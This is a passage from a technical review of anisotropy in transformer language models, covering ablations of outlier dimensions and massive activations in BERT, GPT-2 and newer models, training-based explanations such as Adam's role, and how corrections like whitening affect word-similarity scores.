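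The effect of zeroing an extreme coordinate is harder to predict in earlier layers, because transformers repeatedly rescale the hidden state by a measure of its overall size. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every transformer examined had a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median. These coordinates dominate the overall size. Suppose that one coordinate is 100 and the other 767 have size 1. Zeroing the large one shrinks the vector's length from about 104 to 28, so after rescaling, the others are all 3.7 times larger than before. This may damage the model's performance even if the large coordinate carried no information. Replacing a coordinate with its average value instead of zero avoids most of this problem, because it removes only the coordinate's variation.

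There are several ways to score the effect. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original probabilities P with the new ones Q:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

The KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after ablation is 0 when they are identical and grows as they move apart. Accuracy depends only on whether the most probable token is correct. Suppose a model gives "queen" a probability of 0.60 and "king" 0.40, and ablation changes these to 0.51 and 0.49. The KL divergence is 0.016, but "queen" is still the top prediction. A change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.0008, but it makes "king" the top prediction. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss.

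### Dominant coordinates in GPT-2 and XLNet

Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time in each of the last four layers of GPT-2, XLNet, BERT and RoBERTa. They averaged the KL divergence over 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text, then compared each coordinate's share of the total divergence with its share of the average cosine.

The rogue dimensions' share of the average cosine did not match their share of the influence on predictions in any of the models. The mismatch was largest in XLNet's last layer, where one coordinate supplied 97% of the average cosine but had almost no influence on the predictions. The three coordinates that dominate GPT-2's last layer also had a negligible effect, while BERT's mismatch was milder. Rogue dimensions often affected the predictions more than ordinary coordinates did, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

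To see what these coordinates respond to, Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate in each layer for 10,000 tokens. The values at position 0, the start of the input, and at full stops often formed groups separate from those at all other tokens. The same coordinate tended to show this pattern across several layers. They concluded that rogue dimensions handle a small part of the model's work, such as punctuation and position.

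That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the plots show only a correlation and the ablation did not measure punctuation or position separately. Averaging also hides local effects. In the last layer, a value that is extreme only at position 0 can affect only the prediction made there, and that prediction has little weight in an average over 10,000.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT

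In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for extreme dimensions in the model's weights instead of in cosine similarities. Each BERT layer ends with layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales the hidden state, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. They selected coordinates where both parameters were at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, numbers 308 and 381. They then ablated a coordinate by setting both its parameters to zero in all layers, which makes it zero in every layer's output for every token.

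The table gives the cross-entropy loss on Wikipedia text for four of the six BERT-family models they tested.

| Model | Full model | Random coordinates disabled | Most damaging outlier disabled | All outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.96 | 3.21 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.00 | 5.23 | 7.85 |

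Disabling both outliers in BERT-base changes only 48 of its 110 million parameters. The loss rises by 2.23, so the geometric mean probability of the correct word falls by a factor of about nine.

Removing the outliers also made fine-tuned models less accurate. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell 27.9 points from 84.1%. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated this over five fine-tuning runs in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. Removing the two outliers lowered average accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random coordinates had no effect.

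However, when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two outlier coordinates before fine-tuning, task scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. BERT can therefore learn these tasks almost as well without them. The large losses from disabling them after fine-tuning show how much the fine-tuned model has come to rely on them.

Puccetti and colleagues found that in BERT-base, the size of a token's value on the outlier coordinates 308 and 381 correlates with how often that token occurs in the training data, far more than it does on random coordinates. For 381, this correlation peaks in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also does the most harm. For 308, the correlation is strongest in the early layers, but disabling the coordinate does the most harm in the late ones. Frequency alone therefore doesn't explain why disabling these coordinates harms BERT.

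Another possible explanation, which Puccetti and colleagues leave as a hypothesis, is that BERT fails without its outliers because it can no longer focus on the special markers at the start and end of the input. In many of BERT's attention heads, nearly all tokens attend to the same few targets, usually these markers or punctuation. In an example from MNLI, this pattern vanished when Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outliers. Across 1,500 text sequences, tokens with large values on the outlier coordinates also tended to receive more attention.

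### Frequent tokens in newer models

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models that predict text from left to right. They gave each model the first 100 words of each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and scored its prediction of the next token.

They defined outlier dimensions using activations, the values that coordinates take when the model runs. They ranked last-layer activations across all coordinates and passages by absolute value and called the top 1% extreme. A coordinate is an outlier dimension if its median activation is extreme, which means that its values are extreme for at least half of the passages. At most 2% of a model's coordinates can therefore be outlier dimensions, or about 100 out of 5,120. The models had between 4 and 38.

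| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens predicted without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
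| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing as many random coordinates as there are outlier dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Zeroing the outlier dimensions themselves lowered the median probability of the correct token in qwen-14b from about 0.25 to 0.04. It made almost no difference in gemma-9b and opt-13b, even though their outlier dimensions are the most extreme, at 17 and 29 standard deviations above the mean activation size. A coordinate's activation size is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

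Ablating the outlier dimensions increased the number of distinct predicted tokens in seven of the eight models, which means that these dimensions had been steering predictions towards a smaller set of tokens. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed everything except the 36 outlier dimensions in pythia-12b, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for 5,015. Guessing frequent words is a sensible fallback, since "the" and "a" alone are the correct answer for 7.5% of the passages.

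To trace the mechanism, Macocco and colleagues split each logit into two sums. With O as the set of outlier dimensions,

λᵀγ(y) = Σ_{i∈O} λᵢγᵢ(y) + Σ_{i∉O} λᵢγᵢ(y)

The first sum is large for frequent tokens because the unembedding vectors align with the hidden states. On many outlier dimensions, a token's unembedding value γᵢ(y) correlates with its frequency, either positively or negatively. If λᵢ is reliably positive and frequent tokens have higher values of γᵢ, the product raises their logits. The same happens if λᵢ is reliably negative and frequent tokens have lower values of γᵢ.

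When pythia-12b predicts one of the tokens its 36 outlier dimensions favor, those dimensions contribute about 5 to that token's logit, which is comparable to the contribution of the other 5,084 coordinates combined. By itself, a logit increase of 5 multiplies a token's odds against another token by e⁵ ≈ 148.

Macocco and colleagues tested whether the outlier dimensions lower the logit of "the" when it doesn't fit the context. They used tokens that the model predicts equally often with and without its outlier dimensions, such as "States". In contexts where pythia-12b predicts "States", the outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the logit of "the" and only a little to that of "States". The model can still predict the rarer word because its other dimensions more than make up the difference. If the outlier dimensions added 5 to "the" and 1 to "States", for example, the other dimensions would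 have to add over 4 more to "States" than to "the".

The outlier dimensions thus act like a constant bonus for frequent tokens, which the other coordinates offset when the context favors a different token. Zeroing the outlier dimensions removes the bonus but leaves the offset, so the model predicts rare tokens too often. In pythia-12b, the full model predicts frequent words more often than they occur, and the ablated model predicts them less often.

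Mistral-7b, llama-8b, olmo2-13b and qwen-14b follow the same pattern. In olmo2-13b, the outlier dimensions lower the logits of all the tokens studied, but lower those of frequent tokens less. This still favors frequent tokens, since only differences between logits matter. In gemma-9b and opt-13b, the contributions of the outlier dimensions add up to nearly zero, which is consistent with the small effect of removing them. Stable-12b is an exception. It loses 19 points of accuracy without its outlier dimensions but then predicts fewer distinct tokens, so the dimensions must serve some other purpose in this model.

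### Massive activations

Some extreme values appear only at particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden states in that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a short input meet this definition. They lie on two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and the largest averages about 2,557.

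The coordinates that hold massive activations are different from those that are large for many tokens. *LLM.int8()* (2022) counts a coordinate as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. Using a version of that criterion, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers of their eight models.

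Sun and colleagues ablated the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting them to their average values left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9%. The model's performance therefore depends on these values being large, but not on their small variations across inputs.

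The damage varies greatly between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.3 to more than 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 10.9 to 110 in Falcon-7B. It had almost no effect in GPT-2, OPT-6.7B or Gemma-3-12B. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be badly affected.

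In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report that one or two early blocks (attention or feed-forward steps) in Llama and Qwen models add the massive activations, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly equal values of the opposite sign. Between these blocks, rescaling shrinks the affected tokens' other coordinates, leaving the tokens with nearly identical vectors. Attention heads can then use such a token as an attention sink, a fixed place to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single coordinate in the input to the responsible feed-forward block controls whether a token develops massive activations.

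Models can also do without the extreme dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalization step at the end of each block. Its largest activation was 520, compared with 3,818 without the extra step. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8, and the attention sinks remained.

Massive activations also affect whitening, because a covariance matrix estimated from middle layers can depend heavily on whether the sample includes first tokens. If a coordinate is 2,557 at the first token of every 128-token sequence and close to zero elsewhere, its variance is about 50,000.

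The boundary between rogue dimensions and massive activations isn't always clear. GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token, where Timkey and van Schijndel also observed extreme values. Some of the rogue dimensions in GPT-2's middle layers are therefore probably coordinates with massive activations.

### Why the results differ

The choice of layers explains part of the disagreement. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's two outliers only in the last layer did not disrupt the model. Disabling them in the last two layers raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.67, and disabling them in all twelve raised it to 4.53. Timkey and van Schijndel changed one layer at a time, so they could not have seen this accumulated damage. But the choice of layers can't be the whole explanation, because Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer and still found large losses.

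They also removed up to 38 coordinates at once, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel removed one. Removing several coordinates together may do damage even if removing each one alone seems harmless. In the large version of GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six increased perplexity more than 300-fold.

Ablation results also depend on how researchers choose the coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked them by their contribution to cosine similarity. For XLNet, Kovaleva and colleagues instead picked the two coordinates whose removal hurt the model most, and disabling these in all layers raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4. These may not be the coordinates that dominate XLNet's cosine similarities, so the two results for XLNet don't necessarily conflict. Puccetti and colleagues made damage to the model part of their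 definition of an outlier. This definition is useful for studying coordinates whose removal harms the model, but it can't be used to show that extreme coordinates are generally important.

The effect of disabling a coordinate can also depend on the test. In BERT-base, disabling coordinate 308 lowered the score on a sentence similarity test by 23.4 points and the score on a grammatical acceptability test by only 2.2, while disabling coordinate 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2. Puccetti and colleagues found a similar contrast in an image transformer, where disabling the two outliers lowered accuracy by 0.1 points with 10 possible classes and by 7.6 with 100.

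An ablation's average effect over all positions can come mostly from damage at a single token. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), removing one direction from the hidden states at every position raised perplexity in several of 19 models, mostly by changing the first token's hidden state. When the first token was left intact, 16 of the 19 models kept at least 90% of their answers to standalone questions.

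The experiments disagree on the direction of the effect. Removing the outliers makes BERT predict more frequent words, but it makes most of the models that Macocco and colleagues studied predict rarer ones. They point to differences in model type and criteria. BERT's output stage may also contribute. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) describes bias terms in that stage that GPT-2 lacks, including one at the very end. If those biases favor frequent words, BERT would rely more on them once removing the outliers had disrupted its use of context. None of these ablation experiments tested this explanation.

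The choice of zero as the replacement value probably also matters for the frequent-token mechanism. If outlier dimensions give frequent tokens a constant bonus, setting them to their average values should preserve most of the accuracy, as it does for massive activations. Macocco and colleagues only set them to zero, so they did not test this.

A coordinate can be useless for comparing meanings and still be necessary for prediction. If it has nearly the same value in every context, it doesn't help to tell contexts apart, but it can still add the same useful amount to the logit of "the" each time. Centering the vectors before computing cosines doesn't affect that contribution, but zeroing the coordinate inside the model removes it.

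High-variance coordinates need more care because they can carry information about the task. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) tested single coordinates of fine-tuned models as classifiers, using only a threshold on each value. Coordinates with higher variance tended to perform better. In judging whether a sentence answers a question, BERT's fifth-largest outlier dimension alone came within 0.56% of the full model's performance. Deleting that coordinate before comparing hidden states would discard information the model uses, while dividing it by its standard deviation would only reduce its weight.

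## Explanations of anisotropy and the training evidence for them

Ablation shows what the extreme dimensions do in a finished model, but not why training produces them. Researchers have looked for the cause in the loss function, the attention mechanism, the optimizer and the early stages of training. Some of these explanations concern different vectors. The loss explanation is about unembedding vectors and the attention explanation is about hidden states, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily count against the other.

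### The loss and rare tokens

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to translate English into German and found that almost all pairs of its word vectors had a positive cosine. The model was tied, so it used the same vectors for input and unembedding. Gao and colleagues called this representation degeneration and traced it to the cross-entropy loss.

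For a context x whose correct next token is t, the loss is

L = −log P(t | x) = −λ(x)ᵀγ(t) + log Σ_y exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

Its gradient with respect to the unembedding vector of any token y is

∂L/∂γ(y) = (P(y | x) − 1[y = t]) λ(x)

where 1[y = t] equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient times a learning rate η. The correct token's vector therefore moves towards the hidden state, and every other token's vector moves away from it by ηP(y | x)λ(x).

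A token that is absent from a batch of contexts x₁, …, x_n is never the correct answer, so its vector only moves away:

Δγ(y) = −η Σᵢ P(y | xᵢ) λ(xᵢ)

Now write each hidden state as λ(xᵢ) = λ̄ + dᵢ, where λ̄ is the mean over the batch and the deviations dᵢ add up to zero. This gives

Δγ(y) = −η λ̄ Σᵢ P(y | xᵢ) − η Σᵢ P(y | xᵢ) dᵢ

The first term points along −λ̄ for every absent token. The second term is zero if the token is equally probable in all the contexts. Rare tokens are absent from most batches, so their vectors drift together in the direction of −λ̄.

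If λ̄ is zero, only the second term remains, and its direction depends on which contexts make the token more probable. The argument therefore works only if the hidden states already have a nonzero mean, and it doesn't explain where that mean comes from. The drift of the unembedding vectors can't create it through the output layer, because the gradient with respect to λ(x) is Σ_y P(y | x)γ(y) − γ(t), and adding the same vector to every γ doesn't change this. In a tied model, the drift can still affect the hidden states, because the unembedding vectors are also the input embeddings.

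Gao and colleagues proved a stronger result for a token that never appears in training. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as the token's vector grows along that direction without limit. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region that contains them) leaves out the origin. They argue that LayerNorm makes this almost certain. LayerNorm makes the coordinates sum to zero before applying its scaling factors gⱼ and biases bⱼ, so every resulting hidden state h satisfies

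Σⱼ hⱼ/gⱼ = Σⱼ bⱼ/gⱼ

Unless the right-hand side is zero, all hidden states lie on a hyperplane that misses the origin. But the hyperplane can still pass very close to the origin, in which case the push it causes would be tiny. The hyperplane is also no longer guaranteed to miss the origin if the final normalization has no bias, as in the Llama models.

Gao and colleagues extended the argument to tokens that do appear, but rarely. They showed that, under certain conditions on the loss, a sufficiently rare token's best vector is close to the best vector for a token that never appears. Since two rare tokens are missing from nearly the same sentences, their best vectors should also be close to each other.

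As a remedy, Gao and colleagues penalized the average cosine between word vectors, which spread the vectors around the origin. The English–German translation score (BLEU) rose from 27.3 to 28.4, and the perplexity of a recurrent language model fell from 52.0 to 50.0. A narrow cone is therefore not necessary for good performance. The result doesn't identify what causes the cone, however, because the penalty would widen it whatever the cause. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that degeneration can still occur under certain conditions despite the penalty.

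### Attention, and whether anisotropy is inherent

Anisotropy also appears in models that work with characters or bytes, which should be nearly free of it if rare tokens were the whole cause. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested four such architectures and found high average cosines between hidden states in at least one layer of every model. The averages tended to be highest in models that both read and predict characters or bytes. This test is not conclusive on its own, because byte frequencies are also skewed and English text rarely uses many of the 256 byte values. Speech transformers are better evidence, with an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper.

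Godey and colleagues connect anisotropy to sharp attention, which concentrates on a few tokens. Each attention head computes a query vector qᵢ and a key vector kⱼ from the tokens' hidden states, and token i attends to token j in proportion to exp(qᵢᵀkⱼ/√d_h), where d_h is the number of coordinates in a query. The researchers fed random sequences of 512 vectors to one untrained transformer block with BERT's initial settings, adding the same offset to every vector. Longer offsets made attention sharper. At every offset length, the average cosine between vectors was slightly higher in the block's outputs than in its inputs.

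A little algebra shows how a shared offset can sharpen attention. Split the queries and keys into means and deviations, qᵢ = q̄ + uᵢ and kⱼ = k̄ + vⱼ. Then

qᵢᵀkⱼ = qᵢᵀk̄ + q̄ᵀvⱼ + uᵢᵀvⱼ

The first term is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. The second grows with the length of the mean query and favors the same keys for every token. A shared offset can therefore sharpen attention by lengthening the mean query, which directs all tokens to the same keys, much as attention sinks do.

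To see whether this happens in training, Godey and colleagues examined checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models. The mean query and mean key drifted in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last, while attention became sharper. They suggest that this alignment helps sharpen attention by increasing the dot products. But the alignment only affects q̄ᵀk̄, which is part of the term that cancels, so the length of the mean query is a more plausible link between the drift and the sharper attention.

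It is also uncertain whether the offset causes sharp attention or the reverse. In an earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), Godey and colleagues noted that training might favor sharp attention for other reasons, which might then produce the offset. The checkpoints come from a single training run and show only that the two developed together.

Several results count against the word "inherent":

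- Two of the image transformers that Godey and colleagues tested, ViT and MiT, had low average cosines in all layers.
- Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, report that Machina and Mercer's *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers* (2024) found large Pythia models to be more isotropic than similar models. Machina and Mercer credited this to Pythia's separate input and output tables.
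- Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small transformers and found low average cosines between their last-layer hidden states.

Attention isn't necessary for anisotropy either. Gao and colleagues observed something similar in a recurrent network. *Lost in State Space* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.9999 between the raw state vectors of Mamba-130M, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. Since transformers can also lack anisotropy, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that attention can use a shared offset and that training often produces one.

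### Adam and the shared drift

The argument from the loss leaves out the tokens that do appear. For any context, the changes to all unembedding vectors under plain gradient descent add up to

η Σ_y (1[y = t] − P(y | x)) λ(x) = 0

because the probabilities sum to 1. As Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out, the mean unembedding vector therefore never moves. Rare tokens still drift along −λ̄, but slowly, because their probabilities are small. Frequent tokens move the other way by enough to balance them.

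Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, breaks this balance. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Suppose a vocabulary has 101 tokens, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.005. Gradient descent moves the correct token's vector by 0.5ηλ and each of the others by −0.005ηλ, so the total is zero. In its first step, Adam effectively divides each gradient by its absolute value, which leaves only the sign. On every coordinate, the correct token moves by η in one direction and each of the other 100 moves by η in the opposite direction, so the mean moves by 99η/101, or about 0.98η.

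Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that, over longer training, a token's average squared gradient is roughly proportional to its frequency. Adam divides gradients by the square root of this average, so a token 10,000 times rarer than another has its gradients scaled up about 100 times more.

Their remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's average squared gradient with the average over the whole vocabulary, so the embedding updates again add up to zero. The table compares three ways of training the embeddings of a tied 125-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, with each row averaged over three runs. The partition ratio is Mu and Viswanath's measure, which is 1 for an even spread. The condition number is for the uncentered matrix E[γγᵀ], calculated here from the singular values that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report.

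| Optimizer for the embeddings | Test loss | Length of mean vector / average length | Partition ratio | Correlation with human similarity ratings | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam | 3.03 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.05 | about 110,000 |
| Coupled Adam | 2.97 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.57 | about 3,500 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.54 | about 180 |

This is the most direct causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the runs differ only in how they treat the embeddings. Under standard Adam, cosines between word vectors barely match human ratings, although the model predicts text almost as well as under Coupled Adam. Coupled Adam still leaves some unevenness. The mean of its embeddings is close to zero, so their condition number of 3,500 must come from uneven variance.

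The effect is smaller in larger models. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, Coupled Adam reduced the relative length of the mean vector from 0.41 to 0.14 and raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.54 to 0.67. The test losses, from one run each, were almost equal at 2.131 and 2.129. After only 52 billion tokens, Coupled Adam had a slightly higher loss than standard Adam.

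Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying causes the remaining drift, in line with Machina and Mercer's explanation for the Pythia models. But in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters and found long mean vectors in the output table at high learning rates, even when the input and output tables were separate. A long mean vector can make all the logits very large, which leads to rounding errors and can derail training. Subtracting the mean after every training step largely prevented this without changing the model's probabilities.

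Kulkarni and colleagues found that small batches and weak weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) also lowered the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which is highest when all its singular values are equal. They suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients in small batches, but they did not test this separately. Models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40 to 80% of the maximum, so the geometry of the unembedding vectors can vary widely between models that predict almost equally well.

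### Adam and the coordinate axes

Adam may also explain why extreme directions line up with single coordinates. Under plain gradient descent, rotating the parameters rotates every step. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps depend on the axes. For a gradient of (1, 0) and a learning rate of η, Adam's first step has length η. If that gradient is rotated by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71), the first step has length 1.41η. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that some random rotations of the parameter space make Adam perform worse.

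*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested the link between Adam and outliers with OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages. OrthoAdam effectively eliminated outlier activations and greatly reduced the kurtosis of the hidden states, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. *S2D* (2026) cites this result, along with findings that models trained with gradient descent have much lower kurtosis than those trained with Adam and that making Adam less adaptive reduces outliers. It concludes that the dominant directions carry meaning but that their extreme magnitudes come mostly from optimization.

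The OrthoAdam experiment is good evidence that Adam produces outliers on single coordinates. It is weaker evidence about magnitudes, because kurtosis depends on the choice of axes, as does a coordinate's share of the cosine. A rotation can lower kurtosis without changing the covariance spectrum, and only the spectrum can show whether the variance has become more even across directions.

### Frequency and gradients in early training

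*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anisotropy forms early in training and then reinforces itself. The researchers tracked tokens' input vectors across checkpoints and measured how far each moved from its average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In the two EuroBERT models, which are trained to fill in hidden words, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1.

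The theory assumes that neighboring vectors lie near a smooth curved surface. A short move of length t along the surface changes the position by about t in the tangent directions, which run along the surface, but only by something on the order of t² in the normal directions, which are perpendicular to it. On the curve y = x²/2, for example, moving 0.1 sideways from the lowest point raises the height by only 0.005. If frequent tokens keep most vectors close to their centers, the vectors vary mainly along the tangent directions.

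The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of error signals and input vectors, so it also lies mainly along these directions. Updating the weights then makes the model rely more on those directions, which strengthens them in the next gradient. Bernas and colleagues conclude that the normal part of the gradient is smaller than the tangent part by a factor proportional to t. This doesn't strictly follow, because they derive only upper bounds on the two parts, and the tangent part could be far below its bound.

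They tested the theory on ten models. For each layer, they used principal component analysis on hidden states from the first 30% of training to approximate the tangent directions. They compared the gradient's average squared size along these directions with its average squared size along an equal number of control directions at right angles to them. In EuroBERT-610m's middle layer, the ratio was 21 early in training and 2.3 in the last 30%. Removing the tangent directions from the early gradients in that layer raised the gradients' IsoScore by 24%, while removing the control directions lowered it by 0.2%. Late in training, removing the tangent directions sometimes made the gradients slightly less even, as in the last layers of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m.

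The controls don't isolate the proposed cause. Along a direction q of length 1, the gradient is Σⱼ δⱼ(xⱼ − μ)ᵀq, where xⱼ is the hidden state of token j, μ is the mean hidden state and δⱼ is the error signal. If the error signals were random noise, the expected squared size of this sum would be proportional to the variance of the hidden states along q. Principal component analysis picks the directions with the most variance, and the controls exclude those directions, so a ratio well above 1 would appear even with random error signals. Shuffling the error signals between tokens would have been a stronger control. The results support one step of the theory, that high-variance directions receive the largest updates, but they don't show that token frequency or curvature gave those directions their high variance.

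### Artifact or signal

The mean of the unembedding vectors is strictly an artifact, because subtracting it changes no prediction. But Cov(γ) doesn't depend on the mean, so the causal inner product would be the same with or without this drift. Whitening depends on the variance that remains. If rare and frequent tokens drift in opposite directions, the difference between them will remain as a high-variance direction. Whitening would reduce the weight of that direction and of the frequency information it carries. The model uses this information for prediction, but it may only interfere with comparisons of meaning.

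The mean of the hidden states, like a nearly constant outlier coordinate, can contribute to predictions without helping to tell contexts apart. On the attention account, the model may also need the mean to focus attention. Either way, centering the vectors before comparing them is harmless, but it is unclear what the attention account implies about the rest of whitening.

*S2D* concludes that Adam inflates the magnitudes of otherwise meaningful directions. If so, whitening is a better correction than deleting coordinates because it keeps those directions. A testable prediction is that models trained on the same data with Adam and OrthoAdam should agree more closely on which words or contexts are similar after whitening than before.

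Bernas and colleagues suggest that anisotropy may be a useful form of regularization that concentrates learning in a few directions that help the model generalize. If so, the high variance of those directions is useful information that whitening discards. Whitening could still help similarity scores, because in their theory the neglected directions carry the curvature of the surface, which could include real distinctions in meaning.

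## Benchmark tests of similarity scores after correction

Researchers test whether a correction improves similarity scores by comparing the scores with human ratings, using benchmarks of word or sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. They compute the cosine for each pair, then the Spearman correlation between cosines and ratings, which is 1 when both rank the pairs in the same order. Correction usually raises this correlation in models trained only to predict text, but sometimes lowers it in models also trained to compare sentences.

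### Five corrections and what they leave uneven

- **Centering** removes the mean but not the differences in variance, so a high-variance coordinate still dominates the cosine.
- **Standardization** evens out single coordinates but not a dominant direction that runs across several of them.
- **All-but-the-top**, Mu and Viswanath's method, deletes the top principal directions after centering. Their rule of thumb is to delete d/100 directions, or about 7 for a model with 768 coordinates. The other directions keep their unequal variances, and any meaning along the deleted ones disappears.
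- **Rank correlation** replaces each value in a vector with its rank among that vector's own values, then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. It needs only the two vectors, whereas the other corrections need statistics from a large collection.
- **Whitening** leaves no differences in variance, but it magnifies noise along low-variance directions.

Rank correlation limits the influence of any single coordinate. In a vector with d = 768 coordinates, one that always has the highest value adds only 3(d − 1)/(d(d + 1)) ≈ 0.004 to the correlation, however extreme it is. But ranking doesn't remove the mean, so if many coordinates have moderately different averages, their order will be similar in every vector and random pairs will still be positively correlated.

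The earlier example, with the already centered vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) and variances of 100 and 1, shows how much similarity scores can differ between corrections.

| Correction | Cosine, original axes | Cosine, axes rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Centering only | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Standardization | 0 | 0.98 |
| Deleting the top principal direction | −1 | −1 |
| Whitening | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the top direction leaves only the coordinate on which the two vectors differ, so they become opposites.

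### Word similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel tested every correction except whitening on GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They used human ratings from four datasets, RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. The ratings are for words without context, so Timkey and van Schijndel gave each word a single vector by averaging its hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. This left 4,577 word pairs. They averaged the correlation with human ratings over the four datasets.

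Standardization did best, improving on the original vectors everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, but often by less. Centering alone helped substantially in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. This fits the earlier removal tests, in which one to three coordinates still controlled the differences between cosines in those layers after centering.

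All-but-the-top generally worked, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Deleting one direction instead of seven gave a better result in RoBERTa, but no number of deleted directions helped significantly in GPT-2's last layer. That is surprising, because seven directions should be enough to cover three rogue dimensions. Standardization also rescales all the other coordinates, so differences in their scales may matter, but the experiment doesn't test this separately.

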